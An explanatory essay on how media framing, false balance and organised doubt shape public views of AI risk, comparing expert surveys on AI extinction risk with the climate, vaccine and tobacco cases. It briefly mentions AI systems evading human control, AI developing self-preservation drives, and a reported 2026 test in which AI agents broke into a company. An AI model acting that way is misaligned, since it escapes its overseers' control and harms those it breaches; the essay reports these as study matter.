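# How media framing and organised opposition shape public views of AI risk

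## What framing, false balance and organised doubt are

Most people learn about health and environmental risks from the news, and seldom from research, so their beliefs depend partly on how journalists report a risk and who supplies them with claims. Reporters may present a well-supported position and a poorly supported one as equals. An industry or a political movement may also organise to spread doubt about a danger. The best-known cases are smoking, vaccines and climate change. The same concerns now arise over artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms range from biased decisions to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The comparison is imperfect because experts disagree about how large the gravest AI risks are, and because some of the companies that build AI warn about it while others in the industry pay to oppose regulation.

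### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, so that a particular problem, cause or remedy stands out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, proposed a definition along these lines because scholars in several disciplines were using the word casually. He wrote that a communicator can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a treatment. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

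Entman illustrated how much a frame can matter with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one, so it would also save 200 on average. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, 22 per cent chose it.

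News stories rarely differ only in wording. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, objected that many supposed framing studies compare stories with different content. For example, a story about the financial risks of a policy gives readers different information from a story about its social consequences. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar went further and argued that the concept of framing had become so loose that it covered a wide range of media effects and explained almost nothing. In AI coverage, an article about job losses and an article about extinction differ in subject as well as presentation, so if their readers come away with different opinions, a researcher cannot attribute the difference to wording alone.

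Agenda-setting concerns whether people think about an issue at all. McCombs and Shaw tested the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and coded the political coverage of the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis major news items gave to issues and the voters' own judgements of which issues mattered was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw noted that correlations do not prove the effect. However, five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill, so it is hard to argue that the outlets were following those voters. If newspapers begin to write about AI every day, readers may come to rank it higher among public problems. Framing concerns whether they then see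 it as a jobs problem, a crime problem or a threat to human survival.

### Why journalists balance their sources

Journalists rarely have the time or training to judge who is right in a technical dispute. In *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005), Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism scholar at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, described two professional norms they rely on instead. The objectivity norm makes a reporter responsible for reproducing a source's claim accurately, not for whether the claim is true. Under the balance norm, she includes the competing claims and trusts that the truth is somewhere among them. Dunwoody pointed out that even specialist science writers cover everything from nanotechnology to stem cells, and that American readers react badly when a reporter declares one position truer than another. Balance therefore also protects a newsroom from looking partisan.

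Dunwoody thought these norms deserved some respect, but she also listed their costs. Coverage makes a subject seem more important, even to specialists. In one comparison, medical papers that *The New York Times* had reported on later received almost 75 per cent more citations from other researchers than matched papers it had ignored. When communication scholars gave people balanced stories to read, the readers concluded that nobody knew the truth, rather than that it lay somewhere in the story. Entman worried that a reporter can follow every rule of objectivity and still adopt the frame of the most skilful source, because a few scattered opposing facts do not add up to a rival frame.

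### False balance and the proposed remedy

False balance is the presentation of two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. Calling a balance false therefore requires first establishing where the evidence lies. Hosting two guests with opposite views on whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is false balance, but the same arrangement may be fair for a question that divides specialists.

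Dunwoody's remedy was weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the journalist describes the disagreement and adds how much evidence, or how many experts, support each side. The journalist reports where specialists currently think the truth lies, without ruling on it. Dunwoody's model was an October 2005 article in *Science* by Richard Kerr about the Atlantic currents that carry warm water towards Europe. Kerr gave the views of scientists who still saw a collapse of the currents as a major concern, then made clear that most of the experts thought a slowdown possible and a collapse unlikely. Because most expert opinion can also be against a catastrophe, as it was here, the method can calm readers as well as alarm them. Dunwoody repeated in *Let’s change how we report truth in science journalism* (2014) that an accurately reported claim may still be untrue.

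Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not be enough to correct false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, noted that vivid individual voices tend to influence people more than statistical summaries do. In his experiments, participants who read two opposing comments perceived less agreement among experts, even when they also saw a full count of the experts' views.

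### The BBC's attempt to apply it

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the broadcaster, asked the geneticist Steve Jones of University College London to assess the BBC's science coverage. A team at Imperial College London analysed a sample of programmes and online items alongside him, and the results were published in *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). The team found no significant factual errors, and Jones praised the coverage overall. But he thought that editors applied the BBC's impartiality rules in an "over-rigid" way and gave too much attention to marginal opinion. A broadcaster can get its facts right and still mislead through its choice of guests and the time it gives them.

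Jones cites a June 2010 item on genetically modified potatoes from the radio programme *Today*, in which a campaigner in the studio made a string of inaccurate claims. She spoke for longer than the plant scientist the reporter had interviewed, and no scientist was there to answer her. He also cites the television programme *Newsnight*, which let a prominent climate change denier speak first, last and longest when an inquiry cleared climate researchers at the University of East Anglia of dishonesty over leaked emails. Because Jones picked these cases himself, they don't show how common the fault was.

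Some senior editors disagreed with Jones, and their arguments have some force. Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, held that science should meet the same test as politics or sport and that context decides which views belong in an item. Ceri Thomas, who edited *Today*, thought that a correct orthodoxy should be able to defeat its critics. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier BBC report on impartiality, did not want the broadcaster to end a debate while articulate opponents remained, though he would not have given them equal time. Minorities are also sometimes right. Jones himself rejected a special exemption for science, and he recalled the Australian researchers who won a Nobel Prize for their seemingly eccentric theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Jana Bennett, then the BBC's director of Vision, came closer to Jones's main complaint. She observed that audiences used to balance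 in political reporting may assume that each view in a scientific dispute deserves the same weight.

The BBC accepted the recommendations, appointed a science editor and trained its staff. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage* reproduced an example managers gave of the new approach, in which *Newsnight*'s science editor had proposed a discussion between two scientific perspectives for an item on primate research. Nearly 200 senior staff had attended workshops on the subject by the time of the BBC Trust's *Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality Review Actions* (2014). The trustees wanted programme makers to find out where the "weight of scientific agreement" lay and make it clear to audiences, without shutting out critics. Managers believed the training had helped but conceded that its exact effect on output was hard to assess.

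Others doubted that it had worked. Jones said in March 2014 that the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). A cross-party committee of MPs made the same criticism of *Today* and other news teams, according to Carbon Brief's *BBC climate coverage singled out for criticism by cross party parliamentary committee*. Nobody in this exchange counted the coverage before and after, so the BBC case is better evidence that a newsroom can adopt the principle than that adopting it changes what audiences hear.

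### Organised doubt

Reporters can produce false balance on their own, whereas organised opposition is a coordinated, funded effort to weaken belief in a risk or support for regulating it. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a party deliberately promotes because it gains from delay. False balance helps manufactured doubt spread, because reporters who feel obliged to find an opposing voice will take one from whoever has prepared it.

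The BBC had received between 45 and 122 complaints about each of five climate programmes or stories, and Jones attributed many of them to an organised response by climate change deniers. He said that deniers also demand a standard of proof that no scientist could meet, publicise any expression of doubt, and treat an expert's admission of uncertainty as a surrender. He warned that a movement that bombards its opponents in this way can look much larger than it is.

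Complaints like these may be evidence of coordination, but not of payment or bad faith. An outsider cannot identify manufactured doubt from the wording of a claim, because a sincere dissenter may say exactly what a paid one says. To establish purpose, an investigator needs evidence about the sponsor, such as internal memos, contracts or accounts.

### From money to public opinion

Anyone who claims that a campaign changed public opinion about a risk is usually assuming a chain of four links:

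1. Money or strategy changes what sources say.
2. Sources change the coverage.
3. Coverage changes perceived consensus, which is the share of experts whom the public believes to agree.
4. Perceived consensus changes belief, worry and support for policy.

Evidence that a campaign changed news coverage is not evidence that the coverage changed public belief, and the effect can shrink at each step between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign alters a tenth of the stories people read, that altering all of them would lower perceived consensus by 5 points, and that each point lost lowers belief by 0.2 points. The campaign then lowers belief by 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, so a real, expensive and dishonest campaign can still have very little effect.

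Researchers have different tools for different links, and no tool covers the whole chain.

| Kind of study | What researchers can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | How far specialists agree, the benchmark for calling a balance false | All four links |
| Company documents | What a sponsor planned, paid for and hoped to gain (link 1) | Whether audiences heard or believed the message |
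| Funding study | Whether funded sources reach different conclusions from unfunded ones (link 1) | Whether money changed their views or went to people who already held them |
| Content analysis, the systematic coding of news items | Which sources and claims appear, and how often (link 2) | What readers took from the coverage |
| Experiment | What a given message does to perceived consensus, belief or policy support (links 3 and 4) | How often people meet such messages in ordinary life |
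| Natural experiment, which uses near-random differences in real exposure, such as a channel's position | What real coverage does to beliefs or behaviour | Usually, whether perceived consensus carried the effect |
| Poll | Levels and trends in perceived consensus and belief | What caused them |

Content analysis is the easiest of these to read too much into. Entman cautioned that a frame found in a text may have no influence on its audience. It is also hard to establish how sources shape coverage. Imperial's researchers found that three quarters of the BBC's broadcast news items about research covered work for which the institution had issued a press release, but the BBC Trust pointed out that the BBC had not necessarily started from the release. The public can also influence the press. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite a study in which the public's framing of an issue substantially affected the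 news.

Jones's account of the MMR scare covers most of the chain. Ill-informed campaigns kept the supposed danger in the news long after experts had discredited it. A research council survey at the height of the panic found that most people took equal airtime to mean equal evidence. Vaccination rates fell sharply. The survey fits the link from coverage to perceived consensus quite well. The fall in vaccination is weaker evidence because it followed the publication of the original paper in 1998, so the timing cannot show how much of the decline came from balanced reporting and how much from the paper itself or from fear.

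### What "AI risk" can mean

Studies of public opinion on AI often use one name for different dangers. Harms already occurring come from the ordinary use of AI systems, as when a court relies on a biased tool to predict reoffending. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do damage, for instance through fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them. Most arguments about existential risk from AI concern this possibility. The categories overlap somewhat, since a good deal of misuse is already occurring, but a finding about one does not apply to another without further evidence.

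The mix also varies between outlets. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) classified the negative effects of AI described in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common category overall. Among US outlets, those on the right wrote most about malicious use, while those on the left wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free news. Still, two Americans who tell a pollster that they worry about AI may have different dangers in mind.

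### Whether the older cases apply

How much the history of tobacco, vaccines and climate change can teach about AI depends partly on whether there is an expert consensus for coverage to distort. There was one on climate change. In one survey that Jones cited, some 97 per cent of specialists considered human activity a significant cause of warming, but in a British poll in early 2010 fewer than half the public thought that scientists agreed. Without such a gap, nobody can show that two-sided coverage misled people about what experts think. Where AI specialists disagree about the size of a risk, a story with two opposed experts may be accurate. A reporter can still mislead by treating one camp's estimate as settled, or by presenting a debate between the extremes when most specialists hold views in between. The level of agreement may also differ between AI risks, such as biased sentencing tools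 and loss of control.

It also matters who funds the people making a claim. A tobacco company that questioned the link between smoking and cancer had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers. In AI, the connection between financial interests and warnings is less clear. A developer may warn about its own technology out of sincere concern, and it may also gain if the warning makes its product look powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Firms that oppose regulation have an interest in playing down risks, but they may be right about a particular law, and groups that campaign for regulation have funders too.

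## How far experts agree about climate, vaccines and AI

The type of evidence on what experts think varies by subject. For climate change, researchers have measured agreement by counting both papers and scientists. For vaccines and autism, they hardly need such counts, because studies of whole populations have examined the link directly. For AI, the main evidence is a handful of surveys, and AI researchers disagree about what those surveys measure.

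### Climate change

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, is the best-known count of climate research. Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science read the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011, found by searching for "global warming" and "global climate change". About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97.1 per cent endorsed the view that humans are causing it. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and 97.2 per cent of the papers rated as taking a position endorsed the same view.

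Critics focused on the two thirds of abstracts that took no position. David Legates and colleagues counted only the abstracts that explicitly blamed humans for most of the warming since 1950, divided by the whole sample, and arrived at 0.3 per cent. That method treats abstracts that take no position as if they expressed doubt. Few abstracts on crop yields, for example, restate why the planet is warming, and when authors rated their whole papers, only about a third took no position. The economist Richard Tol had better grounds for criticism. He found inconsistencies in the volunteers' ratings and argued that the search terms produced an unrepresentative sample, though he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

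Later studies using other methods reached similar or higher figures. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) drew 3,000 papers at random from the climate literature since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human causation. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) surveyed earth scientists and found that agreement on human causation ranged from 91 per cent among all respondents to 98.7 per cent among 153 confirmed climate experts. The figure varies by several points depending on who counts as an expert, but under any of these definitions, a broadcaster who gives both sides equal time badly misrepresents expert opinion. The consensus on the cause of the warming does not extend to every forecast of the damage or to what governments should do, so two-sided coverage of those questions may be fair.

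### Vaccines and autism

The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism goes back to a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. They described 12 children with bowel and developmental disorders, and reported that parents or doctors had linked the vaccine to behavioural problems in eight of them. A study of 12 children with no comparison group cannot show that the vaccine causes autism, because some children will develop signs of autism soon after a vaccination by coincidence.

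Danish researchers could compare autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children because national registers record both vaccinations and diagnoses. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed about 537,000 children and found no higher risk of autism among the vaccinated. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed about 657,000 children born later and found that vaccinated children had 0.93 times the risk of unvaccinated ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). These data are difficult to reconcile with an increase in risk of more than about 2 per cent. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after a panel of the UK's General Medical Council had found him dishonest. An editor can use the cohort studies to judge a proposed debate on MMR and autism, without needing a poll of doctors.

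### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers cannot run cohort studies of an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so they have asked AI specialists for their judgement. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys, with four rounds since 2016.

For the 2023 round, the project wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The resulting preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, made headlines around the world for its figures on extinction. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent when the question had no time limit, 5 per cent when it covered the next 100 years, and 10 per cent when it asked specifically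 about humans failing to control advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean for the version with no time limit was much higher than the median, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave large figures. In the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, Korzekwa and co-authors reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

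AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth and latest round. It appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. On the version of the question with no time limit, the median answer was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

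The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. The mean rose by only about 2 points, and if answers cluster at round numbers such as 5 and 10, the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. The response rate also fell from 15 per cent to 10, so some of the change may reflect a different mix of respondents. The respondents were divided on policy. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly, and 29 per cent if it continued at the current pace.

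These answers also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found this very plausible, 33 per cent somewhat plausible and 8 per cent not at all plausible. The poll is too small to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

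### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the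 main threats to humanity's survival.

In October 2025 Grace published AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply on the survey's method. It is most convincing in answering the suspicion that worried people filled in the survey and others ignored it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the extinction questions. Only 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about those impacts gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.

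Dietterich's complaint about presupposition is harder to answer. The three extinction questions, as AI Impacts prints them, do not ask anyone to assume high-level machine intelligence, and a respondent who thinks the idea absurd can answer zero. But the form of a question can shape the answer even without a stated assumption. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that only one experiment has found this effect, and that someone who meant one in a million but wanted a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. That makes it unlikely that most respondents were rounding up, but it doesn't explain why a different prompt changed the answers so much.

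Grace concedes that respondents' forecasts are inconsistent across different wordings of a question. In the fourth round, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. She also accepts that many respondents may have had permanent disempowerment in mind more than literal extinction, so a headline about "extinction" can mislead. She treats the numbers as rough guesses, but values them because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

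In mid-2024, researchers at University College London asked people who had written AI preprints to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, ahead of misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which the team coded separately, so the 3 per cent somewhat understates concern about loss of control. When asked to weigh benefits against risks, 87 per cent thought the benefits were greater or the two balanced.

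The same team's Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, had a subtitle saying that the survey suggested they were not. The data don't support such a broad answer, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name deepfakes as the main worry, especially if she expects to see their effects every day. Even among the AI Impacts respondents, 83 per cent in the fourth round thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

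Each team has also criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for the probability of extinction conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Most of the people either team contacted never answered, and AI Impacts points out that only 4 per cent of those the London team invited ended up in the London data, compared with 15 per cent for its own survey. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 15 per cent includes everyone who entered any answer. The nearest equivalent measure is the share who reached the end, which was 14 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023 and about 5 per cent for the London survey.

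### Who counts as an expert

Myers could define a climate expert by publications on climate change, but there is no such obvious qualification for forecasting what AI will do to humanity. Someone who designs training algorithms knows how current systems work but may know little about forecasting or how governments respond to danger. The London team cites research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people slightly further from it.

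The choice of venues determines whose opinions the survey counts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences might well have ranked discrimination or privacy above extinction. In the other direction, the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues it covers. These staff see the most capable systems first, but their salaries also depend on those systems.

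Interviews with such insiders give much higher numbers, mainly because of how the interviewees were selected rather than what they know from the inside. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews and has so far published 12 of them, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it recruited through its own contacts and that mostly people with something to say agreed to speak. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40 and 60 per cent, on a question adapted from one to which AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent in 2023.

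Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those he approached. Their answers fell into two clusters, one regarding AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other expecting advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

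The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts more widely, but it may instead be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. About 10 of his respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a fellowship he belonged to. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The overall level of concern found in a survey could therefore depend on how many people from each group are invited.

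Understanding the other side's arguments better may not close the gap either. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and by the end each group could summarise the other's case well.

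At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1 per cent, and the worried group's was 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics mostly started from the observation that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the medians were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. The two groups were therefore much closer on whether AI could go very badly than on whether it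 would do so this century. The 22 participants were hand-picked, so their answers offer some evidence of why people disagree but none of how common each view is.

### One expert from each side

Suppose 97 of 100 experts agree, but a programme gives equal time to one expert from each side, and a viewer who knows nothing else concludes that experts are evenly split. The viewer then believes that 50 per cent of experts dissent, about 17 times the true figure of 3 per cent.

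A programme that gives both sides equal time would plainly misrepresent expert opinion on climate, but it would be close to accurate on whether AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment. If 40 in 100 researchers do, equal time is off by 10 points. In the survey's fourth round 51 in 100 did, which puts equal time off by 1 point, less than the uncertainty in the survey.

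How closely equal time matches a claim's actual support depends on the claim, as the following table shows. A minus sign means that equal time makes the claim look less popular than it is.

| Claim | Measured support | Support implied by equal time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing global warming (Cook and colleagues, papers with a position) | 97% | 50% | −47 points |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | 77% | 50% | −27 points |
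| The chance of extinction or similar from AI is at least 10% (fourth round, Portfolio) | 51% | 50% | −1 point |
| The chance is at least 25% (fourth round, Portfolio) | 26% | 50% | +24 points |
| Existential risk is what worries me most about AI (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3% | 50% | +47 points |

If the worried guest says that there are serious risks, equal time probably understates expert support for that position. If the guest says that extinction is more likely than not, equal time makes support look at least roughly twice as high as it is, because no more than 26 per cent of respondents can have given a figure that high. These estimates are rough because the rows come from different samples and different kinds of question. Respondents can also accept a risk and think that others exaggerate it. In Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent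 thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at effectively zero. In the fourth round, 49 per cent of respondents answered below 10 per cent, 25 per cent between 10 and 25, and 26 per cent at 25 or above. A debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun would match the even split at 10 per cent but would not represent most of the people on either side of it. A panel of four would reflect the responses better if it had two members from the lowest group and one from each of the others. Many AI researchers would fit neither side of the usual debate. The London team cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

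Reporters can also make different estimates look alike. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) drew its figure from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. That sounds like the fourth round's median, but the survey question included disempowerment as well as extinction and allowed a century or more. Under Dunwoody's weight-of-evidence approach, a reporter would give Hubinger's estimate alongside the wider survey's question and findings, and note that only a tenth of those invited replied.

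Both sceptics and worriers can use these numbers to complain of false balance. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast their 3 per cent figure with the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, found many bold claims with little support, and blamed famous technology figures and media attention for giving those claims weight. On this view, a journalist who gives extinction as much prominence as present harms exaggerates a minority concern.

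People who worry about AI risk start from the share of researchers who think the danger is real. AI Impacts objects that the public has often been told that nobody in AI is worried, which its surveys contradict. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) observe that sceptical arguments have had extensive media coverage but little rigorous academic examination. On this view, giving a sceptic equal time to dismiss the whole subject is more than a fair share, since most of Field's respondents thought that AI researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

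## What company documents show about tobacco, oil and sugar

Researchers looking for evidence of a sponsor's purpose have internal papers from the tobacco, oil and sugar industries, though in very different amounts.

### How the files became public

Tobacco companies kept their research and legal files private for about four decades. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes how that ended. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, stole confidential papers, and two lawyers leaked them to Congress. An anonymous sender using the name "Mr. Butts" also delivered papers to Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *JAMA* published the first academic studies of the papers in July 1995, including *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*. Because the papers were leaked, readers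 could not know what the leakers had left out.

Lawsuits by US states later forced tobacco companies to hand over far more documents, and the 1998 settlement that ended most of those cases required further releases. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents. An archive of that size lets historians check whether a damning memo was typical of the company or the work of one employee.

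The oil and sugar collections are much smaller than the tobacco one. In 2015 Inside Climate News and the Los Angeles Times published internal papers from Exxon, and the company then put some of them on its own website. Cristin Kearns, a dentist who became a researcher at UCSF, found letters between the sugar industry and two academics without relying on a leak or a court case. According to UCSF's *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016), her team analysed more than 340 documents.

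### Tobacco

In late 1953, newspapers were reporting experiments that linked cigarettes to cancer in mice. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts that on 14 December the heads of almost every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to turn to public relations. They hired Hill and Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

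The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran on 4 January 1954. According to *TIRC Announced*, a document in the tobacco archive, it appeared in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. In it, the companies questioned the research, assured readers that cigarettes were safe, and promised to pay for impartial studies through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The public had been told the committee was a scientific body, but a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, ran it from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

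Tobacco companies were more candid in later memos. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer, assessed the damage a forthcoming report by the US Surgeon General might do. He wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

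The most famous document is a 1969 Brown and Williamson proposal, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes. Its unnamed author wrote "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. The author suggested putting defensive editorial text into cigarette advertisements, and hoped that a public controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health", so he or she may have believed some of the industry's case. The memo is direct evidence that someone at the company wanted a controversy, but it doesn't show that the company adopted the plan.

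A 1972 memo is better evidence of what the industry as a whole was doing, because its author was describing the past. Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote it to the institute's president. According to a court filing reproduced by SourceWatch, Panzer said the industry had followed a single strategy for nearly twenty years, which included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He also proposed a new publicity campaign.

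The US government sued the main tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the effects of second-hand smoke. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the corrective statements she ordered began to appear in newspapers in 2017. Her findings carry more weight than a historian's reading of the companies' internal memos, because the companies' lawyers could put the memos in context and call witnesses.

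### Oil

In April 1998 *The New York Times* obtained a "Global Climate Science Communications Plan". A group that included staff from oil companies and conservative policy organisations had drafted it at the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association. The drafters wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and media coverage showed "balance". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. An API representative said the trade groups whose members would have to pay for the plan had not formally approved it. The plan, like the 1969 tobacco memo, is therefore stronger evidence of its drafters' aims than of what anyone did.

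The main study of ExxonMobil, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), compares what the company wrote for different readers. Supran and Oreskes analysed 187 documents by Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed when they merged in 1999. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. One researcher coded every document, and the other independently coded a random 36 to check the results. The advertisements in the sample were "advertorials", paid pieces written in the style of editorials and printed on the opinion page of *The New York Times*.

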